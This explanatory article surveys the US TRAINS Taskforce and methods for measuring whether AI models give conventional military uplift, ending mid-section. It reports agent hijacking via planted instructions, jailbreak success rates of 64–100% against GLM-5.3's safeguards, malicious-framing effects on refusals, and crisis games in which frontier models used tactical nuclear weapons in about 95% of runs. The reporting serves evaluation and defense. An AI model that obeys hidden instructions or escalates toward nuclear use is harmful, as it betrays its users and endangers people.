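# Testing AI Models for Conventional Military Uplift: The TRAINS Taskforce and the Policy Debate

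## What is the TRAINS Taskforce, and why does its list include conventional military capabilities?

The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is a US interagency group that coordinates testing of advanced AI models for dangers to national security and public safety. The Department of Commerce announced it on 20 November 2024, and a small testing center inside the department chairs it. That center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had been renamed again by October 2026.

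Most of the domains on the taskforce's list are long-standing worries in AI policy: nuclear and radiological material, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and critical infrastructure. The list also includes "conventional military capabilities", which is odder because armies openly seek these capabilities, companies lawfully sell them, and there is little public information on how to test an AI model for them.

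### Frontier models, uplift and conventional force

The models at issue are frontier models. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. Being general-purpose matters for military questions because a model that can schedule deliveries for a supermarket chain may also be able to schedule fuel convoys for an army, although nobody trained it to do so.

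Uplift is how much more a person or organisation can do with a model than the best they could do without it. A model's answer can look alarming but give no uplift if the user could have found the same information in a field manual or with a search engine. Uplift also depends on the user. A militia with no trained planners might gain a lot from a model that would not help a large general staff.

Conventional military capability is the ability to fight with means other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It covers artillery, drones and missiles with ordinary explosive warheads, as well as the planning, intelligence, logistics and engineering behind them. Cyber operations are a separate category, both in the TRAINS list and elsewhere. Conventional and CBRN capabilities overlap somewhat, since some missiles can carry either a nuclear or an ordinary warhead. The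 more important difference for testers is that nearly every state maintains conventional forces, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate reason to want help with a nerve agent. Evidence that a model helps with conventional tasks therefore does not by itself show a problem.

### The announcement of November 2024

The taskforce's founding text is a press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. According to the release, the taskforce would enable coordinated research and testing across domains "such as" radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, "and more". The two quoted phrases mean the list was a set of examples from the start.

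CAISI chairs the taskforce, and NIST named its first members from four other departments. The Defense Department's members were the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified systems, and the Pentagon's AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Energy Department joined with ten of its national laboratories, and Homeland Security joined with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles its cyber defense. The health department's member was the National Institutes of Health.

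NIST planned for them to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get a model to give harmful help or behave harmfully. The stated purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI and to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation to undermine national security".

Other accounts from the time add little about the conventional domain. An article by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), one of the ten laboratories, about its own part in the work quoted the psychologist Jessica Baweja, who expected the taskforce to evaluate models before deployment and find out whether people could use them for harmful activities. The article does not mention conventional capabilities. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* does not mention them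 either, but its summary of the domains also omits chemical and biological security, so a domain's absence from that summary is weak evidence that the taskforce had no interest in it.

### How the list compares with the tests that the White House ordered

NIST presented TRAINS as a way to carry out the National Security Memorandum, which President Biden had issued four weeks earlier, on 24 October 2024. The memorandum's orders on testing, in Section 3.3, made CAISI the main point of contact for AI developers, put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release, and told other agencies to build classified tests in their own fields. The table compares the domains in the TRAINS announcement with those orders.

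| Domain in the TRAINS announcement | Matching order in section 3.3 of the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear security | The Energy Department is to seek a capability for rapid, systematic testing within 120 days, and to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 180 |
| Chemical and biological security | CAISI is to include these weapons in its unclassified tests. With Energy and Homeland Security, it is to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations within 210 days |
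| Cybersecurity | CAISI is to test for help with offensive cyber operations, and the NSA is to develop rapid classified tests within 120 days |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate test of models. CISA is to continue its existing duties in applying CAISI's guidance |
| Conventional military capabilities | None |

So section 3.3 does not name conventional capabilities. It has no separate test for critical infrastructure either, but critical infrastructure at least has a responsible agency and a standing instruction. The TRAINS list also does not name two things the White House told CAISI to examine: whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, and whether they could automate the building of other dangerous models. The words "and more" in the list may cover them.

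Neither the announcement nor the public text of section 3.3 explains why the list includes conventional capabilities, so any reason has to be inferred.

The memorandum left room for CAISI to add a domain on its own judgment. Its order to test at least two frontier models before release ends the list of dangers with "other risks identified by AISI", CAISI's original name. The memorandum also has a classified annex that covers, among other things, how to counter adversaries' uses of AI that threaten the United States. An instruction about conventional forces would fit there, but it is unknown whether the annex contains one.

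The taskforce's membership may also partly explain why its list includes conventional military capabilities. NIST expected each agency to contribute its own expertise. The NSA has an obvious role in cyber testing and the Energy Department in nuclear testing, while the natural subject for the rest of the Defense Department is ordinary warfare. Since the Pentagon's AI office is a member, the taskforce might well have listed that subject without being told to, though this is only a plausible guess.

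"Testing for conventional military capabilities" could mean checking whether a model is good enough for American forces to use, or checking what a hostile state or group could do with it. Under section 3.3(d) of the memorandum, CAISI's responsibilities do not include evaluating AI for the government's own national security use, which is left to the agencies that want to use it. Together with the stated aim of stopping misuse by adversaries, this makes the second meaning much more likely for TRAINS. It is not quite conclusive, because the restriction applies to CAISI and not to the other members. The Defense Department may test models for its own purposes and could bring the results to the taskforce.

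### June 2025: a new name and three named risks

When TRAINS began, its future looked doubtful. Defense One noted that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, intended to repeal the executive order under which Biden had created the AI Safety Institute. The new administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

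CAISI kept the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. It was to focus on what Lutnick called "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Conventional capabilities are not among these examples, but a comparison with the White House's 2024 memorandum suggests that this was not a decision to drop them. The memorandum had assigned cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy to the center's unclassified tests, plus other risks as appropriate. Of the four named subjects, only autonomy is missing from Lutnick's examples. Conventional capabilities had been only on the taskforce's list.

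Other parts of the statement do not specify a domain. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition in AI, and to develop evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A study of how much a Chinese model could help a military staff would fit either task. The word "demonstrable" may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of examples, since a risk can be demonstrated only if someone can measure it.

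In a note added to the original announcement by 4 May 2026, NIST described TRAINS as still growing under CAISI's leadership, with participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not identify the new participants. The 2024 list of domains, including conventional military capabilities, remains unchanged on the same page. This is the best public evidence that the domain is still part of the taskforce's remit, but it is weak evidence of actual testing.

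### June 2026: classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities

A month after that note, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a second route for government testing, focused on hacking. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models".

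The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" for early use. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, noted that the 30 days come before release to those partners, so they end earlier than they would if counted back from public release. By its own terms, the order does not create a mandatory license.

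The order mentions neither CAISI nor TRAINS, though it gives Commerce a consulting role through the director of NIST. It doesn't mention conventional capabilities either, and that omission matters more in practice than it did in 2025 because this order sets a threshold and doesn't just list examples. California, New York and Illinois, as Latham & Watkins explained, define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with the line at 10²⁶ operations. A rule like that covers any large enough model, whatever it can do. Because the federal threshold depends on cyber capability, the order as worded would exclude a model that was excellent at planning an artillery campaign but mediocre at breaking into computers. In practice the strongest general models tend to be good at many things, so the NSA may well receive the models that matter for conventional uplift too. It would receive them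 because of their cyber capability, however, and the order doesn't require anyone to test them for military planning, though it doesn't forbid such tests or end existing ones.

The administration finished the framework in August, a White House official told CBS News, but the official would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The reported details suggest a narrow scope. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test of hacking capabilities, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that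 the plan exempts those models. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News, so it is unknown whether any part of the framework covers more than cyber capabilities.

### Autumn 2026: CAISSI and the White House

At the end of September, Trump announced that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Federal agencies followed, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

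The center's mandate barely changed when it was renamed. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same duties as Lutnick did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The examples of demonstrable risks are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Because "such as" still precedes them, the mandate could also cover conventional capabilities, though it doesn't name them.

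A change in who directs the staff could have more effect. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. Reuters also described the center as having a role in the framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, although the June order does not mention it. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In that story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or mute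 findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

The center's current allocation is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News reported that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on models. With so little money, the center has to choose what to test, and both its written mandate and one of its new supervisors point toward cyber risks. If work on conventional capabilities continues, it probably relies heavily on the Defense Department's people and facilities.

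## What would count as conventional military uplift, and how could it be measured?

"Conventional military capabilities" is too broad to test as a single subject. It includes tasks as different as writing a supply schedule and designing a guidance system, and a model could be good at one and useless at the other. A tester has to pick a task, decide who the user is, and choose a baseline to compare the result with.

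### Kinds of task and kinds of user

NIST did not break the domain down when it announced TRAINS, so the division below is only one reasonable way of doing so. In the first row, "courses of action" are the alternative plans a military staff offers its commander.

| Kind of task | What a model might help produce | What a test could score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Courses of action and their risks | Expert ratings, hours spent | Whether the force can carry out the plan |
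| Intelligence analysis | An assessment drawn from many uneven reports | Accuracy against a known answer | Access to good sources |
| Logistics | Schedules for supply and repair | Deliveries made on time in a simulation | Stocks, vehicles, roads |
| Control of drones | Software that coordinates several aircraft | Performance in a simulator | Jamming, weather, the supply of aircraft |
| Weapons engineering | Calculations and fault-finding | Correctness, as engineers judge it | Materials, machine tools, test sites |

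Logistics is probably the easiest of these to score, because a simulation can count late deliveries. Planning is the hardest, because it has no answer key and a good plan sometimes fails.

Uplift depends as much on who is using the model as on the task. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticizes developers for often leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes six attributes to specify before a test begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang designed the scheme for CBRN and cyber misuse, but it suits tests of conventional military uplift at least as well, because the possible users differ so much.

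An armed group may have years to work but few trained planners and little equipment. A model could teach it a lot, but it could act on only some of what it learned. A weaker state has officers, a budget and some industry, but may be short of analysts and engineers. It may gain the most if a model can do the missing specialists' work, because it already has the means to use that work. A major power employs experts in all these fields and may have strong models of its own. It would gain mainly in speed and volume, and one more foreign model might add nothing. These are only guesses about where uplift would appear.

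### What the three usual methods can show

For CBRN and cyber misuse, Zhang identifies three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials with human participants.

In an automated test, the model works alone on a fixed set of questions or simulated tasks, and software grades the results. Such tests are easy to repeat, and evaluators can use them to compare, for example, an American and a Chinese model on the same tasks. Logistics and drone control suit this method well because a simulator can score performance. CAISI has drafted guidance for automated tests, AI 800-2. According to NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

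An automated test has no human user, however, so it measures what the model can do but not how much it helps a user. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. These scores are good evidence that the models knew the material, but they don't measure how much of that knowledge a beginner could extract and use.

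Red-teaming for conventional capabilities would need specialists such as retired staff officers, intelligence analysts or weapons engineers. An experienced logistician can notice that an elegant plan leaves half the force without fuel, which an automatic grader might miss. But the logistician also has knowledge that a militia lacks, so red-teaming sessions may overstate what the militia could achieve with a model's help. These sessions also usually lack a control group. Refusals are harder to interpret than in chemistry, because a student of military history and a hostile planner can ask the same question.

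An uplift trial measures the difference directly. Experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, drew on interviews with 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such trials. Trials also need many participants and a lot of time, so a sensible tester would probably use automated tests to find the tasks where a model looks strong, ask specialists which of those strengths matter, and run trials only on those.

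None of these methods can easily prove that a model is harmless, because a model that fails a planning exercise may later pass it with better instructions or a mapping tool. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### An invented example

The simplest measure of uplift is a subtraction:

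uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

In a hypothetical test, 40 novices each plan the movement of a military unit through a fictional country. Half of them, chosen at random, may use a model. Judges who don't know which plans came from which group then decide whether each plan is sound.

Six of 20 novices (30%) produce a sound plan without the model, and 13 of 20 (65%) do with it, an uplift of 35 percentage points.

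With groups this small, luck could account for much of the difference. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary between such trials, is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or about 14.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 6 to 64 points. So the model probably helps, but the trial is too small to show whether the improvement is slight or very large. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 22 to 48 points.

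Now suppose trained staff attempt the same task. Without the model, 18 of 20 succeed, and with it 19 of 20 do, an uplift of only 5 percentage points. Because 90% succeed without help, no model could raise their success rate by more than 10 points. Confirming a true gain of 5 points would also be impractical, because a trial would need more than 400 trained people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

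But the average planning time falls from 20 hours to 5. A staff could compare four plans in the time that one used to take, or give its units 15 more hours to prepare. A test that measures only success would miss almost all of this gain. If the organizers had set a deadline of eight hours, few of the staff working unaided would have finished, and the same speed-up would have greatly raised the success rate. The measured uplift therefore depends partly on the deadline, which the organizers should set to match a real situation.

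Measured uplift also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Evaluators call the danger a model adds to what is already available its marginal risk, but Zhang notes that they often struggle to agree on the baseline. If 11 of 20 novices could have produced a sound plan with a free open-weight model, the new model's uplift over that alternative is 10 percentage points rather than 35. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is more useful for deciding whether to release this particular model, because the larger one describes what AI in general does for novices.

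### Why CBRN tests are a poor template

Testers have more practice with CBRN weapons, but their methods benefit from having a forbidden end product. An evaluator can divide the work of making a banned weapon into stages and measure how much further a novice gets with a model's help. Getting further is bad, almost regardless of who the novice is. Help with conventional military tasks is harder to judge because a sound supply plan, for example, is as useful to a defender as to an aggressor.

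Planning is also harder to score because it has no end product to test. Chemists can check whether a reaction yielded the intended substance, but two experienced colonels can disagree about whether a plan is good. Any trial of planning would need several judges per plan and a check on how often they agree.

Uplift is also hard to measure in skilled users, a problem that CBRN testers are beginning to face. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that it might soon be unable to clearly rule out the next level of capability. In conventional warfare, states are the main users from the start, and their officers begin near the top of any scale designed for novices.

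Equipment and training limit what a better plan can achieve. This is also true in biology, where a novice still needs a laboratory, but an army depends on many more things. In the invented example, the model cut planning time by 75%. If loading and moving the vehicles takes another 48 hours, the whole operation shortens by only 22%, from 68 hours to 53. A force without enough drivers or fuel might gain nothing. Testers could partly allow for this by giving participants a realistic inventory and rejecting plans that exceed it.

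Finally, military advantage is relative. If both sides cut their planning time from 20 hours to 5, neither gets ahead. If one side needed 20 hours and its opponent only 10, and both now need 5, the slower side has caught up, even though both have the same model. A trial that studies only one side cannot detect these effects, but a wargame could if the organizers ran it with the model on neither side, on each side in turn, and on both. They would need to run each version many times because the result of a single game depends so much on chance and the players. Giving both sides the model might matter for safety even if neither gains an advantage, since faster planning on both sides could favor whoever attacks first.

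### The NIST draft and other guidance

On 24 November 2026, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, released a draft on measuring uplift, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened the draft to public comment until 22 February 2027. The draft's title does not restrict it to biology or hacking, so the Pentagon's members of TRAINS, or anyone else, can use the comment period to point out what is different about military tasks before NIST settles the text.

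Researchers outside the government have been working on the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers five principles and 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering and are meant to make trials transparent, repeatable and verifiable. Paskov and colleagues document emerging solutions, including standardized task libraries and testing infrastructure with recorded versions.

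A shared task library for conventional capabilities would let agencies compare results, which they couldn't do if each invented its own exercise. The exercises could use fictional countries and forces, with some kept private so that developers can't train their models on them. Recording which versions of the model, tools and safeguards were tested also matters, because models change quickly. A trial with serving officers might take months to arrange, and the developer may have replaced any of these by the time it ends.

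Publishing scenarios and scoring rules lets outsiders check a trial, but a realistic military scenario and its results may be classified. The agencies could still specify the user, the baseline and the measure of success in writing before the trial starts. Zhang recommends doing this for assumptions about attackers and likens it to the analysis plans that medical researchers write in advance. The public would learn little from a confidential plan, but officials reading the results could tell whether the testers had changed any of these terms after seeing them.

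### How much uplift is too much?

Even when uplift has been measured precisely, someone still has to decide what to do about it. AI companies set out their plans in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they will look for and the precautions they will take if a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

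"Material uplift" is open to the same criticism. A company's promise of safeguards against it means little until the company explains how much uplift is material, for which users, and compared with what. If the company set the threshold at 20 percentage points, the novices' estimated uplift of 35 points would exceed it, but the lower end of the interval, 6 points, would be well below it. The company might act only if the whole interval were above the threshold, while a cautious government might act if any part of it were. The trained staff's uplift would fall far short of 20 points if measured by success, even though they worked four times as fast, so the company would need a separate threshold for time.

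The choice of baseline can also undermine a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If five successive models each add 7 points to what the best earlier model allowed, the total gain is 35 points, yet each release stays well below a threshold of 20 points. Keeping a control group with no AI would reveal the cumulative gain.

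Vague thresholds have some justification. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. The uncertainty is greater for conventional capabilities, and a number chosen today could be badly wrong. But a company can commit to a user, a baseline and a way of handling error without knowing the right number. A more basic gap is that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to find risks they hadn't already identified, because their frameworks concentrate on set categories such as CBRN and cyber. A surprising result in military planning might therefore not trigger any threshold.

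### Reliability is a separate question

Armies that adopt AI test it mainly to find out whether it will work. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined how much confidence such testing can justify.

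Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that AI agents weaken. One is that the system used in the field is the same as the one tested. An agent with a memory changes as it works, and it may select its own sources and tools. Another is that components that work well separately will work well together, but such agents can produce conflicting results when combined. Small variations also accumulate when each output becomes the next step's input. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can support narrow claims, such as good behavior within a bounded mission, but not broad claims about the whole system.

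A model can provide uplift without being reliable. In the invented trial, the model more than doubled the novices' success rate, but novices using it still failed 35% of the time, and no army should accept a planning system with that record. Conversely, a very reliable system provides no uplift if it only repeats what a good staff already does.

Caution requires opposite assumptions in the two kinds of test. Someone certifying a system for soldiers should assume that it will encounter bad data and hostile interference. To test for dangerous uplift, an evaluator should assume a capable, patient user and give the model good instructions, suitable tools and several attempts. Otherwise the test will understate what an adversary could get out of the model.

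Reliability affects uplift when users cannot recognize a mistake. A trained planner can ask for ten drafts and discard nine, but a novice may follow the most confidently worded one, fail badly, and end up worse off than without the model. A trial should therefore record how badly plans fail as well as how often they succeed.

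## What has been tested, and what does the public evidence show?

CAISI and its predecessor published at least eight evaluations of named AI models between November 2024 and September 2026, and none covered conventional military capability. The center ran two with its British counterpart in late 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The other six assessed Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

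### The published evaluations

| Published | Model | What the center tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1 | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | General performance, including cyber and software; cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
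| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, scientific knowledge, mathematics, censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, agent hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber |

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that an AI agent abandons its user's task. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

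Almost all the capability scores in these evaluations measure raw performance rather than uplift, but some results bear indirectly on military use. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. If an army let such an agent read captured documents, its enemy would have a way to steer the agent, which would reduce whatever uplift the model offered.

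For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined the results into a single capability score, using a method that examiners developed for grading students and exam questions together. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converted capability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

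The eight-month lag may not apply to AI-assisted staff work in a Chinese army relying on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, none of them military, and the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied a lot between tests. GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 78% and 44% on rewriting software tools in another programming language. The gap in military planning could fall anywhere in this range. Military planning is probably more like the software task, since both require many dependent steps, but nobody has published a test that would settle the question.

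For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 30 requests for help with hacking. It gave each request a clearly malicious purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The model never refused in a separate set of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without the malicious framing. It seems to have reacted to the stated purpose more than to the work itself. This problem would be worse in the conventional domain, because a hostile planner can ask for something like a supply schedule without stating a purpose.

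CAISI also warned that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards altogether. The next version, GLM-5.3, was no harder to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The capabilities of models like these therefore matter more than their refusals.

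CAISI's test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, run jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest in form to a military exercise of anything CAISI has published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test, in which the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

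A tester could build a logistics or planning exercise in the same way, as a chain of dependent steps, and count how many the model completes. However, the exercise would have the same weaknesses. UK AISI and CAISI noted that their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately left a path through it. Similarly, testing a campaign plan against an enemy who never reacts would show very little about whether the plan would work against one who does.

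### The unpublished evaluations

The published evaluations are a small part of CAISI's work. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, and for joint research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Only five of the eight published evaluations had appeared by that date. One of those covered three models, so the two counts may use different units, but most of the center's tests had no public report of their own.

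According to the announcement, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do without refusals interfering. This matters even for military tasks that a model would normally help with, because a safeguard meant for something else, such as explosives, could interrupt a test of weapons engineering.

Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. A Pentagon specialist could therefore run a classified planning exercise on an unreleased model with its safeguards removed under the existing agreements. CAISI did not say whether anyone has done so. It described the evaluations as covering "national security-related capabilities and risks" and did not break them down by domain.

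The lack of a published military result is therefore only weak evidence that the government has not tested models for military uplift. It is better evidence about the government's priorities. CAISI has published detailed scores for hacking, which is also a sensitive subject. In July it reported both Kimi K3's average progress and the number of times the model completed the attack. If CAISI had an established unclassified benchmark for military logistics, at least one of these reports would probably have mentioned it.

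### What the halt to public reports covered

The published record became harder to interpret in 2026. The center was reportedly told in June to stop issuing public reports. In August, according to ABC News, Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. By November, the outlet was reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

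That description is not literally true. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), its Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July and its GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September. In October, it worked with the NSA and CISA to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), guidance for developers on what to do when AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. CAISI released its draft on measuring uplift in late November.

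All three model assessments published after June were of Chinese models, which suggests that the halt covered only reports on American ones. Chinese models may have been exempt because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, a directive the center cited when it released its DeepSeek results.

This is an inference, and the earlier record complicates it. CAISI's public evaluations had concentrated on Chinese models since 2025, so a halt limited to American models would have changed little that outsiders could see. It may mainly have stopped reports still in preparation. The halt also did not stop all publication of results for American models, since the GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5.

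This means the public is more likely to see a conventional-capability test result for a Chinese model than for an American one. Such a result would be useful because any army or armed group can obtain an open-weight Chinese model. But it would not cover the strongest American models, which the TRAINS Taskforce was set up to keep adversaries from misusing.

### Machine planners against human ones

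Outside CAISI's work, the US Air Force has published some of the most relevant numbers. In 2025 it ran the DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, in which battle managers and software worked on the same simulated problems. Battle managers must quickly decide things such as which aircraft to send against which target.

The Air Force reported that human crews took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action and that 48% of these were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best machine system. It also reported that the machines were up to 90% faster, which would mean about two minutes if that maximum applied to the 19-minute figure.

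This test includes human crews as a baseline, which CAISI's published tests lack. But the difference of 49 percentage points is not uplift, because the software worked alone rather than helping a crew. A crew that received the software's plans might reject good ones or spend most of the saved time checking them. It might also catch the 3% of plans that are bad and do better than either the crew or the software alone.

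The comparison probably also overstates the machines' performance, because the Air Force reported the best of several systems, and the best of a group has usually had some luck. A fairer test would choose the winner on one set of problems and score it on another. Vendors also built this software for battle management, so its success doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would do as well. Answering the TRAINS question would require repeating the experiment with a frontier model that an adversary could obtain.

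Research on complete planning systems is less advanced, at least in public. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) proposed a design covering all four parts of the planning phase: analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, comparing them through wargames or simulations, and choosing one. The design would use a language model to interpret the operational plan, together with maps, images and other data about the battlefield. Park works at South Korea's defense ministry and Kim at its defense research agency.

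This blueprint measures neither uplift nor performance, and the researchers acknowledge that secrecy leaves few public evaluations of complete systems. Their analysis can still help in designing a test because it shows how an early mistake spreads. Planners choose a course of action partly by predicting what the enemy will do, so a wrong prediction can spoil an otherwise sensible plan. An exercise that gives the model a correct description of the enemy avoids this difficulty and would probably overstate how useful the model is in war.

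### Crisis games and a robot dog

Researchers have also run simulations, described by Park and colleagues, in which language models play the leaders of opposing states, generate strategies and respond to each other's moves. In one such study, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games.

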